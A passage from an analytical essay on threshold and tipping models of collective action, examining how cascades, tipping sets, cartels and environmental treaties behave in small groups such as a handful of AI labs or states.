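When thresholds are evenly spread, the exact solution becomes very simple. The probability of a full cascade is the number of instigators divided by the number of actors:

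P(everyone joins) = M / N

One instigator therefore succeeds completely 20 percent of the time in a group of five and 1 percent of the time in a crowd of 100, so an organizer with a single reliable supporter would prefer the small group.

Part of this advantage comes from the instigator making up a larger share of the small group. If the share stays the same, so does the probability, so 20 instigators in a crowd of 100 also have a 20 percent chance of bringing in everyone. But falling short matters less in a big crowd. In a population of a million with 20 percent instigators, the holdouts would average about 20 people, and the cascade would still count as a success. In a group of five, a single holdout is a fifth of the group. If that holdout is a lab that keeps training while the other four pause, its decision may matter most.

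### How many actors make a crowd

No fixed group size makes a mass model reliable, and near the tipping point the size required is enormous. Ishikawa and Fontanari examined populations with Beta(2,2) thresholds and exactly the critical share of instigators. Even as these populations grow, their outcomes remain split. Half stall with around 25 percent taking part, and in the other half everyone joins. Average participation approaches 62.5 percent, but hardly any population ends up at that level.

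Chance still decides the result in a range around the critical share. The width of this range is proportional to 1/√N, so halving it takes four times as many people. By the limiting formula, a population of 10,000 goes from a 10 percent to a 90 percent chance of a full cascade as the share of instigators rises from about 10.6 to 11.6 percent. That range is narrow enough to treat the tipping point as sharp for most purposes.

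But the limiting formula becomes accurate slowly. Its error shrinks in proportion to N^(−1/6), so halving it takes 64 times as many actors. The reason is again that a cascade can stop at any gap near the bottleneck. The formula accounts only for a gap at the 25 percent level, so it overestimates the chance of a full cascade. Ishikawa and Fontanari could still see this error in simulations with ten million actors.

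Crowds become predictable at much smaller sizes when the share of instigators is far from the critical share. With 20 percent instigators, the chance that nobody follows them is 64.5 percent in a group of five and 42 percent in a group of ten, but only about one in 6,500 in a crowd of 100. Threshold models can therefore work for groups smaller than a city. In a group of five, though, the outcome is uncertain unless everyone is an instigator. Even with two instigators, the other three all join only 49 percent of the time.

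### People who act on a whim

These calculations all assume that people obey their thresholds exactly, so someone with a threshold of 2 never joins a lone rioter. Real people are less consistent, and one person who acts before their threshold is met could fill the gap that would otherwise stop a cascade.

Macy and Evtushenko tested this by replacing the strict rule with a probability. If an actor's threshold is T percent and current participation is L percent, the chance of taking part at the next step is:

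p = 1 / (1 + e^(0.2 × (T − L)))

An actor whose threshold equals current participation joins half the time. When participation is 10 points below the threshold, the actor joins 12 percent of the time, and when it is 20 points below, 2 percent of the time. Participants can also drop out by mistake. Averaged over all distances from the threshold, actors break the strict threshold rule about 3 percent of the time.

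The simulated groups had normally distributed thresholds with an average of 25 percent and a standard deviation of 12.2 points, the spread at which Granovetter's equilibrium jumps. When people in groups of 100 followed the strict rule, a quarter of the cascades reached nearly everybody and the rest failed. With a little randomness in each person's behavior, all the groups of 100 reached full participation within about 25 steps, and groups of 1,000 took about ten. The randomness made the groups more predictable because somebody was nearly always available to fill a gap in the thresholds.

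Groups of ten got little of this benefit. After 100 steps, the standard deviation of participation across groups was still 21 percentage points, compared with 27 under the strict rule. Macy and Evtushenko attribute this to the wider gaps in small samples and to small groups having fewer people who might bridge a gap by mistake.

The first reason is that one missing participant is a larger share of a small group. In a crowd of 100, an actor who is one participant short of their threshold is 1 percentage point short, and under the formula joins 45 percent of the time. In a group of five, the same actor is 20 points short and joins 2 percent of the time. This difference depends on measuring actors' inconsistency in percentage points. If they instead misjudged how many others they needed by a fixed number of people, small groups would lose part of this disadvantage.

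Time also makes a chance cascade more likely. A 2 percent chance repeated over 100 steps gives the actor in the group of five an 84 percent chance of joining by mistake at least once, although the next step may undo it. A crowd in a square can go through many such steps in an afternoon. Governments and companies seldom reconsider a major decision a hundred times, so they have far fewer opportunities to start a cascade by mistake.

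Macy and Evtushenko conclude that the leader of a large group can try to raise general enthusiasm and then wait, because an instigator may eventually emerge unprompted, but the leader of a small group with little time has to make sure that everyone shows up, especially the instigators. In their simulations, random mistakes sometimes rescued a cascade that would have failed, but never ruined one that would have succeeded. This suggests that when a promising cascade collapses, the cause is more likely to be who was in the group than random mistakes.

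### Five labs are not a random sample

A defender of the crowd model could reply that none of this would have surprised its inventor, Granovetter, who explained the failure of his second riot by "the gap in the frequency distribution". The riot example was always about a particular missing person, and it applies at least as well to five actors as to 100.

This reply is right about the riot, since one actor in the wrong place can hold up a group of any size. But it does not extend to critical percentages. The one-ninth in the Beta(2,2) example and the 24.2 percent in the naming-game model are both properties of smooth curves, and a group of five has no such curve.

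But the exact solution is also limited, because it treats the actors as random draws. Granovetter admitted that it might be a stretch to regard every crowd as a random sample of a city, but he cited evidence that groups of people who meet casually do form more or less at random. The companies that build frontier models and the states that border a particular sea are not groups formed in this way.

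A city also has many gatherings, each with a new crowd. In another of Granovetter's examples, each gathering has a 10 percent chance of turning into a large riot. A town with one gathering will probably stay quiet, but a city with ten has a 65 percent chance of at least one riot. Over enough gatherings, the share that become riots will be about 10 percent. There is only one set of leading AI labs, with one set of thresholds, whatever those are. An observer who knows the distribution of thresholds but nothing about the individual actors should expect a full cascade with a probability of 16.1 percent.

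The formula also assumes that the actors' thresholds are drawn independently. Firms that share investors, regulators and a pool of employees are unlikely to have independent thresholds. In the extreme case, all four followers have the same threshold, drawn once from Beta(2,2). Then either all four follow the instigator at once, with probability 10.4 percent, or none of them ever does. Partial cascades are impossible, and a full one is less likely than with independent thresholds.

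Knowing a little about particular actors can change the forecast more than any refinement of the formula. If an observer learns that one specific member of the group of five would certainly follow the instigator, and still knows nothing about the other three, the chance of a full cascade rises from 16 to 49 percent. If the observer learns instead that this member would refuse even after all the others had joined, the chance drops to zero.

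## When it matters who joins and not how many

The calculations so far assume that actors respond only to how many others have joined. In a large crowd people can hardly do otherwise, because nobody can keep track of thousands of strangers. But a government deciding whether to limit its fishing fleet knows which of its neighbors have already done so, and it may care about only one of them. A lab may likewise watch only its closest rival. Such an actor might join after one other has, or hold out after three have, depending on who they are.

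### Sixteen sets and five counts

An actor in a group of five faces four others, each of whom has either joined or not. That makes 2⁴ = 16 possible sets of participants, including the empty one. A threshold model distinguishes these sets only by size, from zero to four. Six of the 16 are pairs, for example, and an actor with a threshold of 2 will join after any of them has.

A more general rule, the set-based threshold, gives each actor a list of sets of other actors. The actor joins when everyone in at least one of those sets is participating. For an actor who faces four others, an ordinary threshold of 2 is the special case in which the list contains all six pairs. Extra participants never put an actor off, so the rule still assumes strategic complements. Even so, an actor who faces four others could have any of 168 different rules of this kind, only six of which are ordinary thresholds: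 joining after zero, one, two, three or four others, or never.

Here is a group of five with set-based thresholds:

| Actor | Joins if these have joined | Smallest set that is enough | Largest set that is not enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | E | 1 (E) | 3 (B, C and D) |
| B | A | 1 (A) | 3 (C, D and E) |
| C | A, or both B and D | 1 (A) | 2 (B and E, or D and E) |
| D | C | 1 (C) | 3 (A, B and E) |
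| E | Both A and C | 2 (A and C) | 3 (for example A, B and D) |

Suppose A is the first of the five actors to join, for its own reasons. B and C follow A, then D follows C, and E joins because both A and C have.

Suppose instead that B and D join first. Together they bring in C, but the process stops there because A and E are waiting for each other. Starting with two participants instead of one produces a final total of three instead of five. Even that total holds only if B can't or won't withdraw. If B drops out because A hasn't joined, C and then D will leave too.

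This group has no fixed percentage at which it tips. One participant in five is enough if it is A or E, but three in five are not enough if they are B, C and D. The individual actors don't have ordinary thresholds either. If they did, the largest set that failed to persuade an actor would always be exactly one member smaller than the smallest set that succeeded, and this isn't true of any actor in the table.

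The order in which actors join, which Granovetter suggested using to estimate thresholds, would mislead an observer here. When A starts the cascade, B and C join after one participant, and D and E join after three. An observer who took these numbers as thresholds would expect B and D together to start a full cascade too. C would join once there were two participants, E would join once there were three, and A would need nobody, since it acted alone the first time.

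Giving some participants more weight than others, as Granovetter did with friends, solves much of the problem. C's rule becomes an ordinary threshold of 2 if A has a weight of 2 and E has a weight of 0. Weights can reproduce 150 of the 168 rules, but each actor needs its own set, because A influences B, C and E but not D.

No set of weights can reproduce the other 18 rules. Suppose E would join if both A and B had, or if both C and D had, but would not join any other pair. A government that follows either both of its allies or both of its rivals might behave this way. The weights of A and B must add up to at least the required total, and so must those of C and D, so the four weights together come to at least twice the required total. But the weights of A and C must fall short of it, and so must those of B and D, so the same four weights must also come to less than twice the required total,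 which is a contradiction.

### A developer and 950 homeowners

A common reason it matters who joins is that some actors can contribute much more than others. *A Theory of the Critical Mass. I* (Oliver, Marwell and Teixeira, 1985) built a theory of collective action around such people. It used "critical mass" to mean a small part of a group that makes big contributions while most members do little or nothing. In the naming game, by contrast, the critical mass was a number of interchangeable people.

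Their main example is a neighborhood of 1,000 homes whose school is about to close. The closure would cost owners an average of $20,000 per home, and a $100,000 legal campaign would certainly prevent it. If every home has a different owner, nobody will pay $100,000 to save $20,000. But a developer who is about to sell 50 of the homes stands to lose $1 million, and would save $900,000 by paying for the whole campaign.

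Partial contributions work the same way. If each dollar raised the chance of success by the same amount, $100 would add a tenth of a percentage point, which is worth $20 to an ordinary owner and $1,000 to the developer. One participant is therefore enough if that participant is the developer.

Whether big contributors bring others in depends on how much each contribution adds to the earlier ones. Oliver and colleagues illustrated this with calls asking a city to fix a pothole. In a middle-class area, the first call gives a 40 percent chance of a repair, the second raises it to 70 percent and the third to 80 percent. Each call adds less than the one before, so a few people get the pothole fixed and their neighbors do nothing. In a poor area with little political influence, 20 calls might produce a 1 percent chance, 40 calls 10 percent and 60 calls 90 percent. The first callers achieve almost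 nothing, so if everyone has similar and modest resources, probably nobody calls.

When each contribution brings a larger return than the last, a few resourceful members can change what everyone else does. Once they have made the early contributions, which bring little return, further contributions become worthwhile and more and more members join. Differences in resources therefore matter much more when returns increase than when they diminish.

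A large group is more likely to include someone with the means and motive to cover the early costs alone. In *The Paradox of Group Size in Collective Action*, Oliver and Marwell (1988) argued that larger groups should therefore act more often than smaller ones, as long as the cost of what they want doesn't rise much with the number who share it. If one actor in 100 fit that description, a random group of 1,000 would almost certainly include one, but a random group of five would include one only about 5 percent of the time. With a few named actors, an analyst has to check whether any of them has both the means and the motive.

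This theory replaces the number of participants with their total contribution, which is still a single number, so a dollar from the developer counts the same as a dollar from anyone else. That suits a legal fund, but in the group of five above, D is waiting for C to join, and no contribution from A and B can substitute for that.

### Tipping sets

*Social Reinforcement* (Heal and Kunreuther, 2010) makes the strongest case that tipping analysis can be repaired for small groups, and it does so without using percentages. It considers groups in which nobody joining and everybody joining are both equilibria. A tipping set is a set of actors such that, if all of them are certain to join, the only equilibrium left is the one in which everybody joins. The set is minimal if no smaller set within it would be enough.

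In the group of five, A alone is a minimal tipping set, and so is E. B and D together are not a tipping set, because A and E can stay out even if B and D are certain to join. The definition works for groups of any size and allows each actor to have different payoffs. Its main restriction is that each new participant must make joining at least slightly more attractive to every other actor.

After the attacks of September 11, 2001, Heal and Kunreuther developed the idea from research on airline security, where the value of one airline's precautions depends on what other airlines do. They later applied it to governments in *Tipping Climate Negotiations* (2011), which argued that a small group of countries might be able to tip the rest into reducing their emissions. That depends on whether some countries' cuts make cuts more attractive to others.

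In their approach, an actor can also have a reason to go first. In one of their examples, each of ten agents earns 0.5 by staying out, or as much as the number of other participants by joining. An agent that joins alone earns nothing, but the other nine then want to join, and the first agent earns 9 from the next round on. A rioter in a crowd of thousands cannot expect to have this effect. An actor in a small group may accept a temporary loss because it knows that it is pivotal, meaning that its own choice decides the collective outcome.

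In another example, agent 1 earns 0.91 by staying out, agent 2 earns 1.82, and so on up to 9.1 for agent 10. As before, joining earns an agent the number of other participants. Agent 1 will therefore join once one other agent has joined, agent 2 once two have, and so on up to agent 9, who needs nine. If agent 10 goes first, agent 1 follows, then agent 2, until everyone is in. If agent 5 goes first, agents 1 to 4 follow, but agent 6 needs six others and only five have joined.

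These agents respond only to how many others have joined, yet it matters who starts. Agent 10 is the best starter because it is the most reluctant, so no other agent depends on it to join later. When agent 5 starts, it is no longer available to join at the point where the sequence needed it.

Heal and Kunreuther conclude that agent 10 alone can tip the group, and they compare it to a dictator. But agent 10 earns 9.1 outside the group and at most 9 inside, so it would rather leave. By these figures, everybody joining is not an equilibrium, although they describe it as one, and somebody would have to pay or compel agent 10 to take part. Changing the multiplier from 0.91 to 0.89 solves this problem, since agent 10 then earns only 8.9 outside. But agent 9 can then tip the group too, so there is no longer a dictator.

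They also prove that a tipping set smaller than "everyone but one" always exists if the group is large enough. Suppose the most reluctant actor would lose 10 by joining alone, and each other participant reduces any actor's loss by at least 3. Any four participants are then enough to make joining worthwhile for everyone else. Four is a small part of a group of 50, but in a group of five it is everyone but one. A group of five can still have a smaller tipping set, as A and E show, but the theorem doesn't guarantee one.

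Finding the set is harder than defining it. Heal and Kunreuther's shortcut is to rank actors by how much their joining encourages others and take them from the top until there are enough. This requires each actor to encourage all the others equally, whoever else has joined, and they acknowledge that this rules out close personal ties. Such ties are common among a few states or firms that know one another well.

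The shortcut fails in the group of five. A appears in the conditions of three other actors, C in those of two, and B, D and E in those of one each. A ranking by influence would therefore put C second and E in a tie for last, but E alone brings in everyone, by way of A, while C alone brings in only D. The shortcut also can't identify agent 10 in the ten-agent example, because every agent there encourages the others equally.

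Tipping sets therefore transfer from crowds to small groups better than critical percentages do. But to use them, an analyst needs to know how each actor would respond to each possible combination of the others joining. With five actors, that means 16 responses for each, or 80 in all.

### When a large actor changes everyone else's threshold

In Granovetter's model, adding one person to a crowd doesn't change anyone else's threshold. But a large actor can change the others' thresholds just by being in the group. *Does One Soros Make a Difference?* (Corsetti, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2004) shows this with a model of currency attacks. The title refers to the financier George Soros.

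In the model, a central bank holds its currency at a fixed exchange rate, and traders decide whether to attack the rate by betting against the currency. The rate collapses if the attacking traders control a large enough share of all funds. The required share is higher when the economy is stronger, and each trader's estimate of that share is slightly inaccurate. A successful attack pays 1, and attacking costs t whether or not it succeeds.

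Suppose first that all traders are small and that t is 0.4. A trader on the borderline between attacking and holding back cannot tell whether most others have received more or less encouraging estimates, so she treats every level of participation as equally likely. If a collapse requires 60 percent of the funds, the attack has a 40 percent chance of success, which just covers its cost. Small traders will therefore bring down any exchange rate that takes less than 60 percent of the funds to collapse, and none that takes more.

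Now give half the funds to one very well-informed trader, who will join any attack that can succeed with its help. If a collapse requires 80 percent, the small traders have to supply only the remaining 30 points out of their 50. That is 60 percent of their own funds, the same proportion as before, so they are now willing to attack a much stronger currency. The effect depends on how well informed the large trader is:

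| Large trader's share of funds | Highest required share at which the rate collapses, large trader far better informed | The same, small traders far better informed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 60% |
| 30% | 72% | 60% |
| 50% | 80% | 67% |
| 80% | 92% | 87% |

These figures apply when everyone's estimates are nearly exact. The "better informed" traders are those whose errors are much smaller than the others'. A large trader with 30 percent of the funds makes no difference if the small traders are far better informed, because they can't rely on it to attack at the right time. It has much more influence if it moves first and the others can see what it did.

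The small traders became more willing to attack once the large trader arrived, so an earlier measurement would have underestimated their willingness. An analyst who estimated the thresholds of four governments in a region could make the same error if a great power then joined the negotiations.

When traders' information is less exact, the model has no general result on whether a large trader makes a collapse more likely. The evidence from real currency crises is also inconclusive. According to Corsetti and colleagues, the International Monetary Fund concluded in 1998 that hedge funds had followed other investors in the Asian crisis rather than led them. A later international study group couldn't agree on whether manipulation by large traders had played a pivotal role.

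The model also has only one large trader. Each small trader is too small to influence anyone else on its own, which keeps the mathematics manageable. Among five labs or five governments, every actor may be large enough to influence the rest, and each would have to consider how its move would change the others' thresholds.

### A third of the world's states

The best-known tipping threshold for governments comes from the political scientists Martha Finnemore and Kathryn Sikkink, who proposed in 1998 that international norms spread in stages. Campaigners first persuade some states to adopt a new standard of behavior. After a tipping point, other states follow more quickly because they want to conform or to gain legitimacy or esteem. Finnemore and Sikkink suggested that this point rarely comes before a third of all states have adopted the norm.

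They called this a tentative hypothesis, and noted that nobody had a theory of why norms tip or a way to predict when. They also said that some states are critical, usually because the norm cannot achieve its purpose without them. For a ban on land mines, these include the countries that make the mines. Others, such as South Africa under Nelson Mandela, have unusual moral authority. Even so, not every critical state has to join. The treaty banning antipersonnel land mines spread rapidly without the United States.

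The one-third figure therefore cannot be sufficient on its own, because it matters which states make up the third. The figure also rests mainly on two cases, women's suffrage and land mines.

For suffrage, Finnemore and Sikkink put the tipping point at 1930, when 20 states, about a third of those that then existed, had given women the vote. About 48 more followed in the next 20 years. Their source, *The Changing Logic of Political Citizenship* (Ramirez, Soysal and Shanahan 1997), covered 133 countries between 1890 and 1990 and found that domestic political factors became less important over the twentieth century while international influences became more important. This supports the idea that later adopters had different reasons from early ones, but reaching a particular number of states need not have caused the change. The share also depends on which countries are counted, since 20 is a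 third of about 60 states but only 15 percent of the 133 countries in the study.

For land mines, Finnemore and Sikkink counted 60 supporting states in May 1997, again about a third. Petrova (2019), in *Naming and Praising in Humanitarian Norm Development*, put the tipping point more than a year earlier, on April 22, 1996. Talks under an existing weapons convention were not going to produce a complete ban, and Canada signaled that it would host a meeting on what to do next. At that point 29 states, or 15 percent, supported an immediate ban. Support had been growing by just over one state a month since August 1994. After April 1996 it grew by nearly five a month for 20 months, and 122 states signed the treaty in December 1997.

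The treaty against cluster munitions began similarly. In September 2006, only eight states had shown support for an international agreement. By the time Norway announced separate negotiations that November, about 30 had done so. In December 2008, 94 states signed the treaty.

Part of this acceleration may come from the way Petrova had to measure support. The early figures count national policies and statements, while the later ones count conference attendance, endorsements of declarations and finally signatures. The 15 percent figure for land mines is the level of support when Canada acted, and it is not clear that the number of supporters caused what followed. Canada, and later Norway, gave other governments a new negotiation to join. Without a state willing to organize a negotiation, another 29 supporters might have had much less effect.

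### Counting ratifications or tracing who follows whom

A more systematic test has to compare the effect of how many states have ratified with the effect of which ones have. Campbell, Marrs and colleagues (2019) did this for environmental treaties between 1972 and 2000 in *Latent influence networks in global environmental politics*. For each treaty and year, they recorded whether each state that could ratify did so.

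In a standard statistical model, states became slightly more likely to ratify as the number of earlier ratifiers rose, as a threshold model would predict. A second model also estimated how each state's ratification affected every other state's chances of ratifying the same treaty over a three-year period. Including these individual links reduced the estimated effect of the total number of ratifiers to zero.

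If every state influenced every other state equally, the individual links would add up to an effect of the total number of ratifications. A model with links can therefore account for that effect, so this result doesn't prove that governments ignore numbers. But the links were far from equal, since most states influenced only a few others and responded to only a few. For example, ratification by Britain made ratification by France more likely, and ratification by Iceland did the same for Norway.

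The model with links fitted past ratifications much better than the standard model, scoring 0.70 against 0.10 on a scale where a perfect model scores 1. Its advantage in forecasting was less clear, because Campbell and colleagues report only that it predicted later ratifications at least as well. Roughly 186 states have more than 34,000 possible links between them, so some of the individual results may be flukes. One of the strongest links, from Cape Verde to Botswana, is surprising. All the estimates are also correlations, and two governments may ratify one after the other because they are responding to the same events.

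Influence could also travel through intermediaries, as it does from E to D in the group of five. Campbell and colleagues used their model to estimate what would have happened if the United States had not ratified the United Nations climate convention in 1992. Russia's estimated chance of ratifying by 2000 fell from 85 percent to about 40 percent, the largest change for any country. They found no significant direct link between the United States and Russia, so most of the effect must have passed through other states.

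Some links were negative. For example, when Qatar ratified a treaty, Kuwait became less likely to ratify it. These links were uncommon, but a set-based threshold cannot represent them because it assumes strategic complements, meaning that one state's ratification never makes another less likely to ratify.

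## When one actor's restraint rewards another for staying out

An actor can often benefit from other actors' restraint without showing any itself, which is a good reason to expect negative links like the one from Qatar to Kuwait in some settings.

Whether joining becomes more or less attractive depends on what the participants are doing. Oil tankers used to pollute the sea by flushing out ballast water mixed with oil. *Tipping versus Cooperating to Supply a Public Good* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2015) describes how MARPOL, an international convention, required tankers to keep oil and ballast water apart, and ports could turn away ships that didn't comply. The choices of shipowners and ports were strategic complements, because shipowners had more reason to install the new equipment as more ports insisted on it, and ports lost less trade by insisting as more tankers carried it.

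If four of the five countries around a fishing ground cut their catches and the fish recover, the fifth country's boats can catch more in a day than before. Keeping them in harbor would then mean giving up more fish than when everyone was overfishing, so the countries' choices are strategic substitutes.

Free riding, or enjoying a benefit without contributing to it, can occur even when actions are not substitutes, meaning that one actor's contribution does not make another's less worthwhile. If cutting pollution costs a country 3 and gives every country 1, including itself, the country loses 2 by making the cut, whatever the others do. A threshold model can represent this case by setting every country's threshold too high to be reached, but it cannot represent an actor like Granovetter's diner, who avoids both empty and crowded restaurants.

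### Four firms out of five

Suppose five identical firms are each deciding whether to hold back from something profitable but dangerous. Each firm that holds back loses 3 but gives every firm, including itself, 1. If at least four hold back, all five also avoid a disaster, which is worth 5 to each.

| Other firms restraining | Payoff from restraining | Payoff from staying out | Gain from restraint |
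|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −2 | 0 | −2 |
| 1 | −1 | 1 | −2 |
| 2 | 0 | 2 | −2 |
| 3 | 6 | 3 | +3 |
| 4 | 7 | 9 | −2 |

A firm gains from restraint only when exactly three others restrain. If nobody restrains, no firm gains by being the first. If four restrain, each earns 6 and would earn only 3 by stopping, while the fifth earns 9 and would earn only 7 by joining them. If all five restrain, each earns 7 but could earn 9 by stopping. So if no firm decides at random, there are only two kinds of equilibrium, one where no firms restrain and one where any four do.

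An analyst using a threshold model would look for the level of participation at which each firm becomes willing to restrain, and would record a threshold of 3 for all five. When four firms are restraining, the fifth firm's threshold is exceeded, so the model predicts that it joins at once. The model would predict either no restraint or complete restraint. Because its curve F(x) never falls, it cannot represent a firm that is willing to restrain when three others do but not when four do.

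A single firm matters here, unlike one rioter among a thousand. If one of the four restraining firms stops, each of the other four firms loses 6. All four restraining firms are therefore pivotal, which is why they stay in. The fifth firm is not pivotal, because the others will avoid the disaster without it. It has no reason of its own to join, since it would lose 2 by doing so, even though each of the others would gain 1 and the five firms' total earnings would rise from 33 to 35.

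### The quarrel over who stays out

All five firms prefer having four firms restrain themselves to having none do so, but each wants to be the one that stays out, because the outsider earns 9 and the others earn 6. There are five equilibria with one outsider, one for each firm, and because the firms are identical, the payoffs don't determine which firm stays out.

Suppose the firms decide simultaneously and each restrains with the same probability p. Restraint loses a firm 2 on its own account and brings it 5 if exactly three others restrain, so the firm is indifferent when the chance of that is 40 percent:

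4p³(1 − p) = 0.4

Two values of p satisfy this, about 68 and 82 percent. At the lower value, the firms avoid the disaster 48 percent of the time and earn 3.7 each on average. At the higher value, they avoid it 77 percent of the time and earn 5.5. Both averages are below the 6 that a firm earns by restraining while a known rival stays out. All five firms, including the four that restrain, would therefore do better if somebody decided which one stays out.

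If the firms decide one after another, publicly and irrevocably, the first should refuse to restrain. The other four then know that the disaster will strike unless they all restrain, and each prefers a payoff of 6 to what it would get otherwise. The first firm gets the others to act by refusing, unlike an instigator in a crowd, who draws others in by joining. But few refusals are irrevocable. A firm that stays out can start restraining later, so the others may wait for it to give in while it waits for them.

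The firms could also take turns staying out, which would earn them 6.6 each on average, or they could pay the outsider to join. If each of the other four paid 0.6, the outsider would earn 9.4 instead of 9, and the other four would earn 6.4 each instead of 6. But paying a holdout to join gives every firm a reason to pose as one.

### Cartels and treaties that stop growing

Economists first studied this problem in cartels, groups of firms that agree to produce less so that the price rises. Firms that stay out get the higher price too, and can sell as much as they like. The economist George Stigler wrote in 1950 that the promoter of a merger could expect from every firm "almost every encouragement, in fact, except participation".

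Stigler thought this would make cartels unstable. d'Aspremont, Jacquemin and colleagues (1983), in *On the stability of collusive price leadership*, showed that his argument holds for a crowd of firms but fails for a finite number. In their model the cartel sets the price and outsiders accept it. They called a cartel stable if no member would earn more by leaving and no outsider would earn more by joining. Working out their numerical example for five firms gives these profits, in thousandths:

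| Firms in the cartel | Profit of each member | Profit of each outsider |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 125 |
| 1 | 126 | 128 |
| 2 | 130 | 136 |
| 3 | 137 | 151 |
| 4 | 149 | 177 |
| 5 | 167 | – |

A third firm gains by joining the first two, because its profit rises from 136 to 137. A fourth firm's profit would fall from 151 to 149 if it joined, so the cartel stops at three. All five firms would earn more in a complete cartel than they do with three in the cartel, but any one of them could then leave and earn 177.

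The proof that some stable cartel always exists starts with one firm and adds another whenever an outsider would gain by joining. A firm that gained by joining would lose by leaving, so no member of the new cartel wants to leave. The process ends when no outsider wants to join or no outsiders remain. This is a kind of cascade, but it can stop because the next firm has become less willing to join. If each firm is too small to affect the price, no cartel is stable, because a member can leave without lowering the price it will then receive.

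In this example, the only stable cartel in any industry of four or more firms has three members. The cartel's share of the industry therefore shrinks toward zero as the number of firms increases. D'Aspremont and colleagues left open whether the same is true for other costs and demands.

In *A Simple Model of Imperfect Competition*, Selten (1973) found that larger cartels fail even when their members cannot cheat. In his model, firms first decide whether to take part in cartel talks, without knowing what the others have decided. Those that take part can sign a binding agreement that limits each member's output. All the firms then choose how much to produce.

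With suitable units, n firms can make a combined profit of at most 1/4, so each gets 1/(4n) if they all join a cartel. A firm that stays out while the rest join earns 1/16. These amounts are equal with four firms. With five, each member's share is only 1/20, so a firm earns more by staying out and complete participation breaks down.

As in the example above, the stable outcomes among Selten's five firms are then that any four form a cartel and one stays out, or that no effective cartel forms. With a four-firm cartel, the outsider earns 0.0625 and each member earns 0.0312. Selten did not accept this cartel as a solution, because the five firms are identical and none has more reason than the others to settle for being a member. He instead had each firm join the talks with the same probability, which works out to 53 percent. An effective cartel then forms 22 percent of the time, and the average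 profit is 0.0304, slightly less than a member earns in a four-firm cartel. With six firms, a cartel forms about 1 percent of the time. Selten therefore called four firms few and six many, with five as the dividing line.

No court can force a state to keep to a treaty, so an environmental treaty has to be self-enforcing, meaning that no member wants to leave and no outsider wants to join. In *The economics of international agreements*, a report for the UN's food agency, Barrett works through an example with ten identical countries. Each country gains w from every unit of pollution that any of them cuts, and a larger constant c makes the cost of its own cuts rise more steeply. Each outsider cuts only as much as is best for itself. Members choose the cuts that are best for them as a group, so each new member leads the others to cut more.

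Suppose k countries have already signed. Subtracting what another country would earn outside from what it would earn as a member gives:

gain from signing = (w²/2c) × k(2 − k)

The gain from signing is positive when one country has signed, zero when two have, and negative from then on. If an indifferent country signs, the treaty stops at three members. The total number of countries does not appear in the formula, so the limit is three whether there are ten countries or 190.

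In Barrett's example, the ten countries' combined benefit is 38,000 without a treaty, 57,200 with three members and 200,000 with all ten. But if all ten had signed, a country that left would raise its own benefit from 20,000 to 32,600. The other nine would cut less in response, but the change would be too small to leave that country worse off.

The limit of three depends on the assumed costs and benefits. Under other assumptions, Barrett found treaties with no members, two members, or every country. But when there are many countries, nearly all of them sign only if cooperation would achieve little. *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (Barrett, 1994) reached a similarly pessimistic conclusion from two models, one of which lets countries respond to one another repeatedly.

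In all three of these numerical examples, everyone joins in a group of three, but at least one actor stays out in a group of five. The exact numbers come from simple equations that assume identical actors, and real firms and states differ. As Barrett noted, these differences may help settle who joins, because some countries gain more from joining than others and are natural members.

### Why few can be easier than many

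The economist Mancur Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that small groups provide shared benefits more readily than large ones. A member of a small group gets a larger share of whatever it helps to provide. That share may even be worth the whole cost, as it was for the developer with 50 homes. Even if no member gains that much, people in a small group can still notice who isn't contributing.

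The five-firm example supports Olson too, since four of the firms do restrain. A firm loses 2 by restraining and gains 5 if the disaster is avoided, so it should restrain if it sees at least a 40 percent chance of being pivotal. If it expects each of the other four to restrain with probability 80 percent, that chance is 41 percent. Suppose instead that 800 members of a group of 1,000 have to restrain, with the same stakes for each. A member who expects each of the others to restrain with probability 80 percent has only about a 3 percent chance of being pivotal, and should stay out. A large group may therefore fail to recruit almost anybody, rather than just its last member as a small group may.

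In a small group, repetition can also make complete restraint stable, even though it is unstable when firms decide only once. Suppose the five firms make the same decision every year, and all agree to restrain until somebody stops, after which nobody will restrain again. A firm that stops earns 9 once and nothing afterwards, instead of 7 every year. It will keep restraining if it values earnings a year away at least 22 percent as much as earnings now, because at that rate 7 every year is worth 7 ÷ (1 − 0.22), or about 9, today.

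If one firm stops restraining, the other four can continue without it and earn 6 each, or carry out their threat and earn nothing, so the firm that stopped may reasonably expect them to reconsider. Barrett's repeated model addresses this problem by allowing only renegotiation-proof agreements, in which the parties would not all prefer to drop the punishment and start again after a breach.

Sustaining cooperation through repeated play can require more patience when there are more firms. In one model with linear costs and demand, identical firms divide a monopoly profit equally until one cheats, then compete forever. Two firms can sustain this arrangement if they value next period's profit at 53 percent or more of this period's. The threshold rises to 64 percent for five firms, 75 percent for ten and 96 percent for 100. Martínez-Martínez and Normann (2025), in *Cooperation in Multiplayer Dilemmas*,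 caution that this pattern does not always hold, since larger groups need less patience in some standard models.

Laboratory markets let researchers vary the number of firms directly. Participants act as firms and choose how much to produce, and every extra unit lowers the price for everyone. Together they earn the most by restricting output, but each can earn more by producing extra while the others hold back. Huck, Normann and Oechssler (2004), in *Two Are Few and Four Are Many*, compared markets with two to five firms and found output more collusive with two than with four. Horstmann, Krämer and Schnurr (2018), in *Number Effects and Tacit Collusion in Experimental Oligopolies*, combined earlier results with two new experiments with 368 participants in total. They found that tacit collusion, which is collusion without explicit agreement, fell from two firms to three and again from three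 to four.

The European Commission appears to have applied a similar limit. When it objected to mergers because they might lead to tacit collusion, its reasoning apparently fitted only markets with two firms of fairly similar size, according to Davies and Olczak (2008).

Firms in smaller markets usually have a stronger incentive to collude as well as fewer rivals to coordinate with. Hanaki and Masiliūnas (2021), in *Market Concentration and Incentives to Collude in Cournot Oligopoly Experiments*, tried to separate the two. In their standard markets, a firm's gain from collusion was 89 percent of its extra profit from cheating when there were two firms, and 64 percent when there were four. They then changed how rivals' output affected the price, so that the ratio was 64 percent with two, three or four firms. Over 20 rounds, smaller groups colluded more in the standard markets, but the number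 of firms had no effect on average output or profit in the adjusted ones.

Martínez-Martínez and Normann also held the main incentives constant, but got the opposite result. Their groups had two, three, four, six or nine members, who could switch between cooperating and defecting at any moment in games that lasted 60 seconds on average. Everyone earned 14 if all cooperated and 10 if nobody did, whatever the group's size. Larger groups still cooperated less. Martínez-Martínez and Normann attribute this to the risk of cooperating without knowing whether the others will, which rises with group size.

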